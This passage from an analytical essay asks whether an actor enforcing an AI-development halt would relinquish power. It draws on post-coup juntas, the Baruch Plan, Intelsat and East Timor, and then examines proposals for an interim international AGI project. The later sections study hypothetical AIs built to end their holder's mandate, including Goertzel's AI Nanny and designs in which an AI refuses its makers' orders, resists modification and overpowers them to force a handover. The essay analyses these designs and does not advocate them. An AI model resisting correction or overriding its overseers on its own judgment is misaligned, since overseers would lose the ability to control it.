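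Bermeo looked at what followed twelve promissory coups between 1990 and 2012. Eleven eventually led to elections. The exception was Haiti, where the officers never held the election and a foreign intervention restored the president they had overthrown. The wait for elections was five months in Honduras, but more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji (after its 2006 coup). The plotters or their favored candidates won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable. Opponents of the coup won in Lesotho, Niger, Pakistan, Thailand and Guinea-Bissau, but of these five countries, only Lesotho later saw political and civil rights improve substantially.

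After its 2006 coup, Thailand's army held free elections in December 2007, as it had promised, and let allies of the prime minister it had overthrown return to office. It seized power again in 2014, this time without mentioning elections.

A junta promises to hold a vote and to leave, but it can hold the vote, win it and stay in power. The Thai army kept both promises for a while, but it could still take power back without anyone's consent, so it hadn't relinquished power in the sense that matters for an AI-enforced halt.

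### Why plotters hold elections at all

The political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans are more hopeful. Pacific Standard's *The Success of the Military Coup* reports their finding that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) reports that two-thirds of the countries that had a coup after 1991 held competitive elections within five years.

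*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) attributes the change to foreign aid. Poor countries lost a major source of aid when the Soviet Union collapsed. The European Union, and later the United States, then began to withhold aid from new regimes that didn't quickly schedule and hold elections, and juntas in aid-dependent countries couldn't get it elsewhere.

The threat also changed who attempted a coup. A plotter now had to expect an election soon afterwards, which somebody with views close to the average voter's would win. Anyone who preferred the sitting ruler's policies to the average voter's would be worse off after a successful coup, and had good reason not to try. Marinov and Goemans did find fewer coups after 1992. A duty to hand over power after an AI halt might similarly deter people who want power for its own sake, if they expect somebody to be able to enforce it.

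Their results are compatible with Bermeo's, since a competitive election can still leave the plotters in office. They also include coups against dictators, which she leaves out. From 1950 to 1989, 14 percent of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years. The share rose to 40 percent from 1990 to 2015, but half of the coups in that later period produced a new dictatorship.

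Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues conclude in *Are coups good for democracy?* that coups don't reliably lead to democracy. They compared each dictatorship in years with and without a recent coup. The link between coups and democracy was too weak to distinguish from chance, but the link between coups and new dictatorships was robust. Michael Miller, another political scientist, reanalyzed the question, and the two sides disagreed about statistical method, chiefly whether to compare each dictatorship with itself or each country with itself. Neither side disputes that coups often lead to new dictatorships.

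Coup leaders have to justify both how they came to power and why they should keep it. In *How to sell a coup*, Grewal and Kureshi (2018) studied how military regimes between 1946 and 2014 dealt with this. Officers who had overthrown an elected leader were less likely to hold elections, except when they had ties to American military aid. A plausible explanation is that holding an election would concede that voters are entitled to choose the government, and voters had chosen the one the officers removed.

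A company that halted AI development because governments had failed to do so might face a similar difficulty, since handing its power to those governments would suggest that it could have trusted them with the halt from the start.

### Six promises since 2020

Since 2020, soldiers have taken power in several African countries, and most gave a date for the end of their rule. The table compares six of these countries.

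| Country and year of coup | Date first promised | What happened to the date | Vote held? | Did the leader stand and win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2020 and 2021 | Early 2022 | Moved to March 2024, then replaced by a renewable five-year term | Not by September 2026 | No vote, but he may stand |
| Burkina Faso, twice in 2022 | 2025, soon brought forward to July 2024 | Extended by five years | Not by mid-2025 | No vote, but he may stand |
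| Niger, 2023 | August 2026 at the latest | Replaced in 2025 by a renewable five-year term | Not by mid-2025 | No vote |
| Chad, 2021 | October 2022 | Extended by two years | May 2024 | Yes |
| Guinea, 2021 | 2025, soon brought forward to the end of 2024 | Missed by a year | December 2025 | Yes |
| Gabon, 2023 | August 2025 | Brought forward by four months | April 2025 | Yes |

Only Gabon voted by the date its ruler first announced, and that ruler, Brice Oligui Nguema, is still in office because he won. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* describes how Oligui Nguema prepared for the vote by filling two-thirds of both houses of parliament with loyalists and appointing all nine judges of the Constitutional Court, which then confirmed his overwhelming victory.

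Guinea's transition charter barred General Mamady Doumbouya and his colleagues from standing for election. A new constitution left out the ban, Doumbouya won more than 86 percent of the vote, and the Supreme Court certified the result in January 2026. Asiedu points out that such courts check whether an election followed the junta's own rules, and that judges who refused to certify a result could lose their posts or their courts. In both countries the transition formally ended, but the ruler stayed. A holder could likewise formally end its mandate but keep power if it had appointed the council that decides what comes next.

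Mahamat Déby took power in Chad when his father, the president, died after visiting a battlefront. The eighteen months he had promised to rule ended on 20 October 2022. That day, security forces shot dead at least fifty people during protests against the extension of his rule.

Mali's junta has moved furthest from its original promise. Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026) reports that the officers who overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020 announced an eighteen-month transition. One of them, Assimi Goïta, removed the interim civilian president in May 2021 and took the post himself. By September 2023 the election planned for early 2024 had been postponed again, supposedly for technical reasons. In 2025 the junta dissolved every political party, and Goïta signed a law giving himself five years in office without an election. According to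 AFP's *Mali junta chief approves law giving him unlimited mandate* (2025), he can renew the term "as many times as necessary, until the country is pacified". International IDEA's *Mali's new charter allows unlimited terms for junta leader* (2025) adds that he and his ministers may stand in any future election. AllAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that he gave a positive account of his record in September 2026, when he was still governing without an election.

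Mali thus replaced a fixed date with a condition, and Goïta judges whether the country meets it. Jihadist groups have fought there since 2012, so he could cite a real danger as his reason for staying in power for decades.

Outside pressure affected what the juntas promised. In January 2022 the regional bloc ECOWAS cut off most of Mali's trade and froze its government's assets after the junta proposed staying for up to five more years. The bloc lifted these sanctions in July, when the junta agreed to leave by March 2024. Burkina Faso and Guinea also accepted earlier dates than they had wanted. All three missed their dates, and in January 2025 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS. The bloc would probably have done better to lift the sanctions in steps as Mali prepared for the election, instead of lifting them in return for a promised date.

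### Officers who left

Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship on 25 April 1974 and promised to hold elections for a constituent assembly within a year. They held the elections on the first anniversary of the coup, although radical officers had come to think the revolution mattered more than the vote, and some urged people to cast blank ballots. About 92 percent of voters turned out, and the moderate parties won easily. The result gave moderate officers a strong argument against the radicals, whom they defeated in a brief confrontation that November.

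The Portuguese army gave up power gradually. General António Ramalho Eanes, who had led the moderates in November 1975, won the presidency in 1976. A council of officers could block legislation until a constitutional revision abolished it in 1982. The officers held the vote on time, as they had promised, but civilians didn't gain full control until eight years after the coup.

Mali's earlier transition was quicker. In March 1991, after soldiers had killed protesters in the capital, Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested the country's dictator, Moussa Traoré. Touré governed through a committee on which civilians held most of the seats, and a national conference of parties, unions and other groups debated a new constitution. He didn't stand in the 1992 election, and that June he handed the presidency to the winner, Alpha Oumar Konaré. Touré returned as an elected president in 2002.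 Junior officers overthrew him in 2012, about a month before an election in which he wasn't a candidate.

In Niger, General Salou Djibo removed President Mamadou Tandja in February 2010, after Tandja had dissolved parliament and extended his own rule by three years. Djibo's junta barred its own members from standing, held free elections early in 2011 and handed power to a former opposition leader. Goemans notes that Djibo had already secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

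Niger's elected governments then lasted twelve years. Sebastian Elischer, who studies West African coups, wrote that when juntas withdraw, "democracies don't emerge" (in ADF's *Coups Rarely End With Smooth Road Back to Civilian Rule*, 2023). Niger was an exception, but according to The Loop's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies*, very few electoral regimes born of a coup in the past thirty years have managed to remove the armed forces or their proxies from executive power.

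### What the kept promises had in common

Dependence on aid is the best-documented influence on whether military rulers give up power, and Mali shows how that influence can disappear. When junior officers took over in 2012, an article in The Monkey Cage predicted a fairly quick return to elections because the country relied on Western aid, and Mali voted the next year. After 2020 the junta broke with France and turned to Russia. An article in The Loop, a political science blog, argues that Russian mercenaries didn't cause the Sahel's retreat from democracy but do insulate and embolden its juntas. After Egypt's army staged a coup in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered it $12 billion. A 2016 Oxford University Press publication cites this as an example of how a powerful sponsor helps coup leaders resist pressure from everyone else.

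Rivalry inside the army helped in Portugal because one faction wanted the election and could defend it. Elsewhere it has only replaced one officer with another. Burkina Faso had its second coup of 2022 eight months after the first, as Tendi (2025) recounts in *The impacts of women before, during and after coups*, and the new ruler eventually abandoned the deadline he had inherited. A split among officers seems to help only when one side gains from keeping the promise, as Pinochet's fellow commanders did after the Chilean plebiscite.

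In Portugal, and in Mali in the early 1990s, parties and unions could recruit candidates, bring crowds into the streets and take over ministries, so the officers had organized civilians to hand power to. A junta that dissolves the parties removes its possible successors along with its critics, and can later say that nobody else is ready to govern.

The clearest difference between the rulers who left and those who stayed is whether they were allowed to stand for election. Touré and Djibo did not stand, while Déby, Doumbouya and Oligui stood and won. A ban may not be why Touré and Djibo left, since officers who already want to go will accept one more readily. It still helps outsiders, because a ruler who means to stay has to remove it first. In Guinea, voters approved a constitution without the ban three months before the presidential election, which gave the public a warning, though a late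 one.

These four influences also tend to occur together, and there are too few cases to say how much each contributes.

### Would an AI holder be more likely to leave?

Opponents of the coup won acceptable elections after five of Bermeo's twelve coups. Adding the three recent votes in Chad, Guinea and Gabon makes that five out of fifteen. Counting juntas that have held no vote would lower the share further, and adding coups against dictators, such as Touré's, would raise it. So perhaps a third of promises to leave lead to a departure, often years late, and this is only a rough starting point for judging a holder's promise.

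A holder with a decisive strategic advantage is less likely to leave than the average junta. Juntas have to pay soldiers and import fuel, and they can lose power to the next colonel. Nearly everything that made them keep their promises depended on these vulnerabilities. A holder might need no aid, and if AI does most of its work, it might also have no rival faction with the means to resist.

The holder would also have to give up more than the juntas in this sample did, including those that kept their promises. Hardly any junta has disarmed on leaving office. Soldiers who return to barracks keep their guns and their careers, and they can come back if the civilians disappoint them, so they lose fairly little by leaving. The holder would have to surrender the AI itself, with no way to recover it.

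On the other hand, a holder that only wanted to halt dangerous AI may care less about staying in office than military rulers do. Officers who govern a country control its budgets, jobs and mines, and after a few years they find these hard to give up. The holder could leave all of that to existing governments. Its leaders would probably have other careers to return to, and some might be glad to stop running a global inspectorate. Sulla resigned once he thought his work was finished, and people with a narrow task may finish sooner than people who want to rebuild a state.

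However, a narrow purpose makes leaving easier only if the task can end or someone else can take it over. Goïta also began with the fairly specific aim of restoring security, and the continuing war is now his reason for staying. An AI halt could last just as long. Touré could leave partly because Konaré was able to govern without him, so a holder that sincerely wants to leave should start building up its successor early, while it still needs other people's help.

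The holder could also bar its leaders from any post in the successor body, under a rule that only other states can change. The ban shouldn't cover the holder's engineers, since the successor may have to employ them to keep enforcing the halt. If the leaders later asked for an exception, other governments would have some warning that they didn't intend to leave.

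## Handing power over in stages

A holder that intends to leave could hand over everything at once or one piece at a time. Suppose a company runs the halt and an international agency is going to replace it. The agency might take over inspections in South America in the first year, the worldwide chip registry in the second, and decisions about which data centers to shut down in the third. Finally, the company would hand over the AI that carries out those decisions.

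Working in stages lets the agency learn the job while people who know it are still there. If its inspectors miss a hidden data center in the first year, the company can deal with it, and the agency can retrain them before it takes on anything larger. The company also learns whether the agency keeps information confidential and makes decisions on time, while the agency learns whether the company hands over each power on schedule. As with Schelling's small contributions to the Red Cross, neither side risks much at any one step.

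If the company can take back the chip registry when the agency makes a mistake, it can also take it back when the agency makes a decision it dislikes. The company has relinquished its power only when it can't recover it without other people's consent. Every staged handover therefore includes at least one step that the company can't undo on its own, so nobody can practice that step first.

### The last step

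That step is probably the transfer of the most capable AI. Inspections and registries are easy to divide by country or task, but control of an AI that can defeat every other system is much harder to divide, because whoever has it can take back everything else.

An insincere holder will therefore complete the early stages, which require it to give up little and gain it time. Suppose outsiders think a holder is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A sincere holder completes each early stage 95 percent of the time, allowing for accidents, and an insincere one 90 percent of the time. After five completed stages, the chance that the holder is sincere rises only from 50 to 57 percent. Completing a single stage that an insincere holder would complete just 30 percent of the time would raise it from 50 to 76 percent. Outsiders should therefore ask early for something the holder would hate to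 lose.

The early stages are better evidence of the agency's competence than of its character. Running a chip registry honestly is little evidence that the agency would turn down a chance to rule the world, because a registry doesn't give it that chance.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place the technology under an international authority.

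The offer began with five consultants to the State Department, among them Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Lilienthal, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. Any national uranium mine would be illegal, so an inspector who found one wouldn't have to work out what its owners intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. It couldn't defend a plant against its host country, but if one country seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar plants they could seize.

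The transfer would go roughly in this order:

1. The United States would tell United Nations delegates enough theory to judge the plan.
2. After countries ratified a charter, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. The Authority would build up its own research, and the United States would give it practical knowledge as each new task required it.
4. America's production plants, its stocks of bomb material, its bombs and Los Alamos would shut down or pass to the Authority, on a schedule that governments would negotiate.

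The consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come early. They thought the rest of the timetable might decide whether countries accepted the plan but wouldn't affect whether it worked. They pointed out that the American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down. They believed the American monopoly couldn't last anyway and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

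President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch toughened it with automatic punishments for violators, which went much further than the consultants had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and give the Authority its full know-how only after the control system was operating and the punishments were in place. A country giving up a winning weapon, he said, "must have more than words to reassure it".

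### Who should go first?

The Soviet Union objected that negotiations couldn't be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce everyone else. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a deadlock in which Washington wanted international agreement before any American reductions, while Moscow wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty requiring countries to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months.

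Each plan's order of steps put most of the early risk on the other side. Under Baruch's plan, foreign geologists would first have searched the Soviet Union for uranium, and might well have found its secret bomb program. If the plan had then collapsed, the Soviet Union would have exposed its program while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

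They also disagreed about the veto. Baruch wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of a violator. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. But the Soviet Union was used to losing votes at the United Nations and expected an American-led majority to decide who had violated the rules. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. The plan got no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

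Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think that Soviet atomic spying, which became public in February 1946, had already turned Truman's government against real sharing. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure others couldn't arm. Barton Bernstein places responsibility on both governments, arguing that neither would take the risks the other required. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

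The consultants probably meant what they wrote, but Truman was probably willing to give up the bombs only as the last step. More sincerity probably wouldn't have helped, since Moscow had no way to detect it. The American stockpile also grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to about fifty in mid-1948, so the United States had more to give up in the last step while everyone was still arguing about the first. A holder that keeps improving its AI during a staged handover would create the same problem, probably much faster.

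### Intelsat

A monopolist gave up control in stages at Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched such satellites, and it wanted other countries to help pay for and use a single worldwide system. The interim treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made an American company, Comsat, the manager. Comsat had 61 percent of the votes, and Britain, the next largest member, had 8.4 percent.

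Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member's share. At the start, Comsat could therefore block anything, but it needed partners, such as Britain and France together, to pass an important measure. New members would reduce the existing members' shares, but the treaty capped the newcomers' combined share at 17 percent, so dilution alone could never bring Comsat below about 51 percent (83 percent of its initial 61 percent).

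The Europeans accepted this partly because the treaty committed everyone to renegotiate. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) had predicted that they would demand assurances about the final structure in return for letting Comsat run the interim system. It also noted that American bargaining power might peak in the first years, while the United States had a monopoly. Comsat would have preferred to deal with the Europeans one at a time. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* said this might be impossible because the Europeans insisted on negotiating together.

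The treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference, and members were to aim for a new treaty in force by January 1970. But the interim terms would continue until something replaced them, so Comsat would stay in control if the talks failed. The talks took 27 months, and the permanent treaty took effect three years late. It was signed in August 1971 and entered into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

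Comsat lost a good deal under the new terms. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, whatever it owned. Comsat would operate the satellites under contract for six more years, after which the organization's own staff would take charge but still contract out as much of the work as practicable. Abbott Washburn, the chief American negotiator, explained the outcome in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Membership grew from 69 to 79 countries during the talks, and Washburn thought Comsat's managers saw that other countries' traffic would grow faster than America's and reduce Comsat's share anyway. He was recalling his own success fourteen years later, so he may make the company sound more farsighted than it was. He also remembered that Comsat's chairman, James McCormick, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

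The other members also had an alternative, as France and West Germany were developing their own communications satellite, partly to strengthen Europe's bargaining position. The United States at first insisted on a single system but eventually agreed to allow regional ones. Comsat had to negotiate because of the conference date, and it had reasons to concede because its customers were becoming more important and could go elsewhere. An AI-enforced halt would remove both reasons to concede, since it exists to stop anyone else from building an alternative. Comsat also had no way to coerce the countries it was handing control to, which made the last step fairly safe for everyone.

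### East Timor

The United Nations came closer to absolute power in East Timor. In August 1999, 78.5 percent of voters there chose to leave Indonesia, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and wrecked most of the territory's infrastructure. In October the Security Council gave a UN mission all legislative and executive authority. Its head, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello, could make laws by signing them. The mission's rule ended on 20 May 2002, when East Timor became independent.

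Vieira de Mello began with an advisory council in December 1999. In 2000 he appointed an all-Timorese council and a cabinet split between Timorese and foreigners. Voters elected an assembly in August 2001, an all-Timorese cabinet took office the next month, and the assembly adopted a constitution in March 2002. The Timorese pushed for each step. In December 2000, Timorese cabinet members threatened to resign because they had titles but very little control over staff or money.

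The UN had no strong reason to resist giving up power. Its member states were paying for the mission and wanted their soldiers home, and the Security Council had to keep extending the mission's mandate. The soldiers ultimately answered to their own governments, so Vieira de Mello couldn't have used them to stay in office. The UN also had an obvious group to hand power to, a national independence movement with overwhelming support.

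In East Timor, the UN handed over security last, formally giving up its remaining responsibility for police and defense in May 2004. In 2006, parts of the new army and police fought each other. The government asked foreign troops to return, and UN police took charge of policing again. They handed it back one district at a time between 2009 and 2011.

This is staging at its best, since outsiders reversed a mistake and then tried again in smaller steps. But it worked because much stronger countries nearby were willing to come back and then leave again. Once a holder has given up its AI, no such outside power would exist. The holder could fill that role itself only by staying strong enough to return, in which case it wouldn't really have left.

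### An interim project for AGI

In January 2026 the research organization Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of notes applying the Intelsat model to AI. The main idea is to let the United States make day-to-day decisions and give other countries real influence over a few important ones. MacAskill sets out the details in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

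The project would build AGI for a coalition led by the United States, with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as the other founding members. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, and other countries that did so without permission would lose all AI-related trade. The coalition would therefore enforce something like a halt on everyone else.

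*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives the reasons for making the arrangement temporary. They argue that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. People don't know how to design a good world government, and they would probably do better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. The project might give power back, but only if it chose to. The draft treaty is therefore explicitly interim and sets a deadline for definitive arrangements, five years after the development of AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

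Two technical measures would restrain the United States in the meantime. The project would encrypt the AI's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and all would have off-switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. MacAskill includes both measures to guard against an American takeover of the data centers once AGI exists.

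The split weights are the more interesting of the two because they address the problem of the last step. Under Baruch's plan the United States would have kept its bombs until the end, whereas splitting the weights would keep any single country from having sole control of the AI at the beginning, so there would be less to hand over later. Six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights over American objections, which makes this a stronger check than anything in the voting rules.

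The split depends on nobody having another copy of the weights, though, and a model normally has to be decrypted to run. The United States would control the ground around half of the data centers, so it might be able to copy the weights while they were in use. MacAskill proposes the split only "if technically feasible". If any one founder could use the off-switches, a blackmailer would need to frighten only the weakest of nine governments to stop the project's AI. If several founders had to agree, a few American allies could, by refusing, keep the AI running for an American government that had taken over.

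### If the renegotiation fails

The draft sets a deadline but doesn't say what happens if the talks fail. Either the interim terms continue, as Intelsat's would have done, or the treaty lapses. If the terms continue, the United States keeps its majority. If the treaty lapses, the United States still has half of the data centers and probably most of the experts, and the other members lose their legal claim on both. The United States does fairly well either way, so it has the least reason to hurry.

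The United States could also prevent a new agreement on its own. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, and its 52 percent of the equity would be more than enough to block them. What it could do beyond blocking depends on who else votes. The other founders would have 15 percent, countries that respect the limits would share 10, and later investors could buy the remaining 23. Companies may invest but can't vote.

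| Who votes | Equity with votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all the equity | 100 | 52% |
| Companies buy the 23 percent on sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders vote | 67 | 78% |

If the treaty counts only equity that carries votes, the United States could reach two-thirds by itself, but only if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percent on sale. As the treaty is drafted, the United States might then be able to amend it alone and remove the deadline. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard, apparently by oversight.

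The start of the five years is also open to dispute. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had become AGI. Choosing its members isn't on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority could presumably choose them, and the United States has one. It could gain many years this way, though the 2045 date sets a limit.

Intelsat's members gained influence as their traffic grew. MacAskill and Hadshar would fix each country's votes, because AI might allow a country to increase its population very quickly and outvote everybody else. The worry is reasonable, but fixed votes would also stop members other than the United States from gaining influence while they wait. Meanwhile, the project could make the United States less dependent on those members' chips, money and researchers, which are the reasons it would have joined. Members should therefore settle as much of the final arrangement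 as possible before AGI, even if people would understand the subject better afterwards.

One remedy would be a fallback that gets steadily worse for the largest member. For example, the American share of the votes could fall by four percentage points for every year past the deadline, with the other members sharing what it lost. It would drop below half in the first year and below a third in the fifth, when the United States would lose its power to block amendments alone. The smaller founders would then have a reason to delay, but from a much weaker position. This assumes that votes still determine what the AI does, so the treaty would have to protect the split weights from amendment by the United States.

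### Authority first, capability first, or both together

A handover to a successor agency could follow three different orders, and each fails in its own way.

If the agency receives **authority first**, it gets the legal right to direct the halt while the holder keeps the AI. This sequence is the most cautious for the holder and the easiest to begin. It also reveals disagreements early, because the agency can give an order the holder dislikes and see how the holder responds. But the agency may end up like the Timorese ministers of 2000, with titles but no means of getting anything done. The holder could let the agency take the blame for unpopular decisions, obey it in small matters, and refuse the final transfer by saying it isn't ready. If the conditions for readiness are as vague as some of those for closing the High Representative's office in Bosnia, the holder could do this for decades.

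Giving the agency the capability first keeps it from being a figurehead, but it puts the AI under the control of people whose powers nobody has defined. East Timor's security forces had weapons before the country's institutions could control them. An agency with the most capable AI would be harder to restrain than the few hundred soldiers who mutinied there, and it could become a second holder with no more right to rule than the first. If the original holder has secretly kept a copy, there would be two holders, each with reason to strike first.

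Moving **both in parallel** means that each new right to give orders comes with the means to enforce them. Suppose the AI accepts new instructions only when people with six of nine keys agree, and the holder starts with all nine. The holder can give up three keys and still act alone with the remaining six. Once it gives up a fourth, it needs the agency's agreement, but it can still block the agency until it gives up the sixth. Outsiders should therefore watch the fourth and sixth transfers, because those are the two that change what the holder can do.

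Between the two, each side can block the other. If the holder and the agency disagree, they might leave the AI without instructions while somebody builds a new data center. They could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand that routine enforcement continues without new approval and that only changes to the AI's task need six keys. The holder might then be content to stay at four or five keys forever, because it could veto any change to a halt that it designed. A date for the sixth key therefore matters more than dates for the first three, and other governments should insist on it while the holder still needs something from them.

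## AI systems designed to end their own mandate

In a staged handover, the holder of the last key still has to decide to give it up, and by then may have little reason to. The holder could instead build its AI at the start so that the AI ends the holder's power on the agreed date. This would be a foreclosure guarantee, since it would remove the holder's option of staying in power.

### The AI Nanny

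Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a system with a built-in ending. Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to delay the *Singularity*, the point at which self-improving AI would transform the world unpredictably, until people knew how to bring it about safely. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance, and in control of a large force of robots. He gave it seven goals:

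- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance;
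- a mandate to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals.

The AI Nanny is temporary because it has a duty to hand over control, and its inhibition against changing its goals is supposed to protect that duty. Goertzel's journal article *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) also covers a version without the duty, which would stay in power and prevent the Singularity forever.

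His argument for trying to build a Nanny has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
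5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a value judgment and the only one that supports an end date. The fourth is the most doubtful. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thought the Nanny avoids the hardest problem, which is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically improves itself. He may be right, but the Nanny still has to predict what most people would oppose and run the world without harming them. Those are large parts of the problem it is meant to give people time to solve.

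Critics asked Goertzel what would happen after the 200 years. He called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and said that if the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. One critic complained that if people solved the problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel agreed, but replied that they would be having a pretty good time anyway. However, the goal he wrote was to hand over control *within* 200 years, which would allow a handover after 20. An AI with the same instruction would have to choose whether to treat 200 years as a maximum, as Goertzel wrote it, or as a minimum, as he defended it.

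Some of the seven goals also conflict, and Goertzel didn't rank them. The Nanny has to give way to a more intelligent AI, but it also has to prevent threatening technologies, so it might stop anyone from building its successor. If a strong majority of people wanted the Nanny to stay in year 200, one goal would require it to leave and another would discourage it from leaving.

Goertzel wasn't worried that the Nanny would come to love power, because he saw "power corrupts" as a statement about human psychology. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power, but Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength. However, even an AI without rivals can have a reason to keep power. An AI that wants to end disease can do more about it while it controls the world, so its duty to leave must outweigh that goal for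 it to step down.

Another critic suspected that the builders would secretly program the Nanny to obey them. Goertzel answered that other people might capture and torture the builders for the password, and that an open, democratic and international project would reduce the risk. The threat of torture is a poor safeguard, because it also endangers honest builders whom others wrongly suspect, and it disappears once the Nanny can protect its makers. Openness is better, because outsiders can look for the override. Goertzel replied "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw after the launch and be unable to undo it.

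### Stopping, refusing and transferring control

The simplest way for an AI to end a mandate is to stop working on the expiry date. The AI needs a reliable clock and some way of making its weights unusable afterwards, but it doesn't need to judge anyone's motives or overpower anyone. However, the mandate's holder keeps the chips, money and staff, and can build another AI without an expiry date. If that takes six months, the holder could start six months early and have the replacement ready when the old system stops. The AI would therefore have to start refusing to help build a replacement long before the expiry date. Stopping also ends the halt unless somebody else can enforce it, which gives the holder a respectable argument for building the replacement.

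The AI could instead go on running but refuse the holder's orders to continue the mandate. For example, it could keep inspecting data centers for the recipient while refusing instructions from the company that used to run it. The AI would have to distinguish forbidden orders from permitted ones, and keep refusing even after the holder reworded the order, retrained the system or restored an older copy. Even an AI that always refused would constrain the holder only as far as the holder depended on it. A holder with a second AI, or enough loyal staff to do the work by hand, could carry on without it.

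The most ambitious design is an AI that would transfer control itself and resist a holder who tried to stay. It would have to identify the right recipient and be able to overpower its makers. But an AI that can overpower its makers on the expiry date can also do so the day before. If it misread the date or handed control to an impostor, nobody could correct it. A holder that decided to stay in the sixth year of an eight-year mandate would also disable the AI then, while it was still supposed to obey. To prevent this, the AI would have to resist modification from the beginning, so its makers would give up control of it years before the handover.

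A milder way to transfer control doesn't require the AI to fight anybody. Suppose the AI takes new instructions only from people who have six of nine keys, as in a staged handover. Its makers could build it to switch from the holder's keys to the recipient's on the expiry date. The holder could still cut the power to the data centers, but that would end the halt it claimed to be protecting, and everyone would notice. This is probably the best of these options, provided that the AI also refuses to help build a replacement.

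### Rules that last for millions of years

One reason to think an AI could keep to a deadline for giving up power is that it might be able to keep to almost any goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly far into the future, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

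Human institutions don't last that long because their founders die, their successors read the rules differently, their staff disobey, and outsiders conquer them. AI could remove each of these causes. Computers can store rules exactly, in many copies that correct one another. For example, if each of five copies independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks, a majority will be corrupted at the same time only about once in 100,000 checks. The founders could also store an AI that understands what they meant, so that their successors can consult it whenever the wording is unclear. Identical copies of a loyal AI could replace the staff, and engineers could restore any copy whose goals had drifted. Outsiders could not conquer an institution that was much stronger than everyone else. All this assumes people can build AIs that really share the institution's goals.

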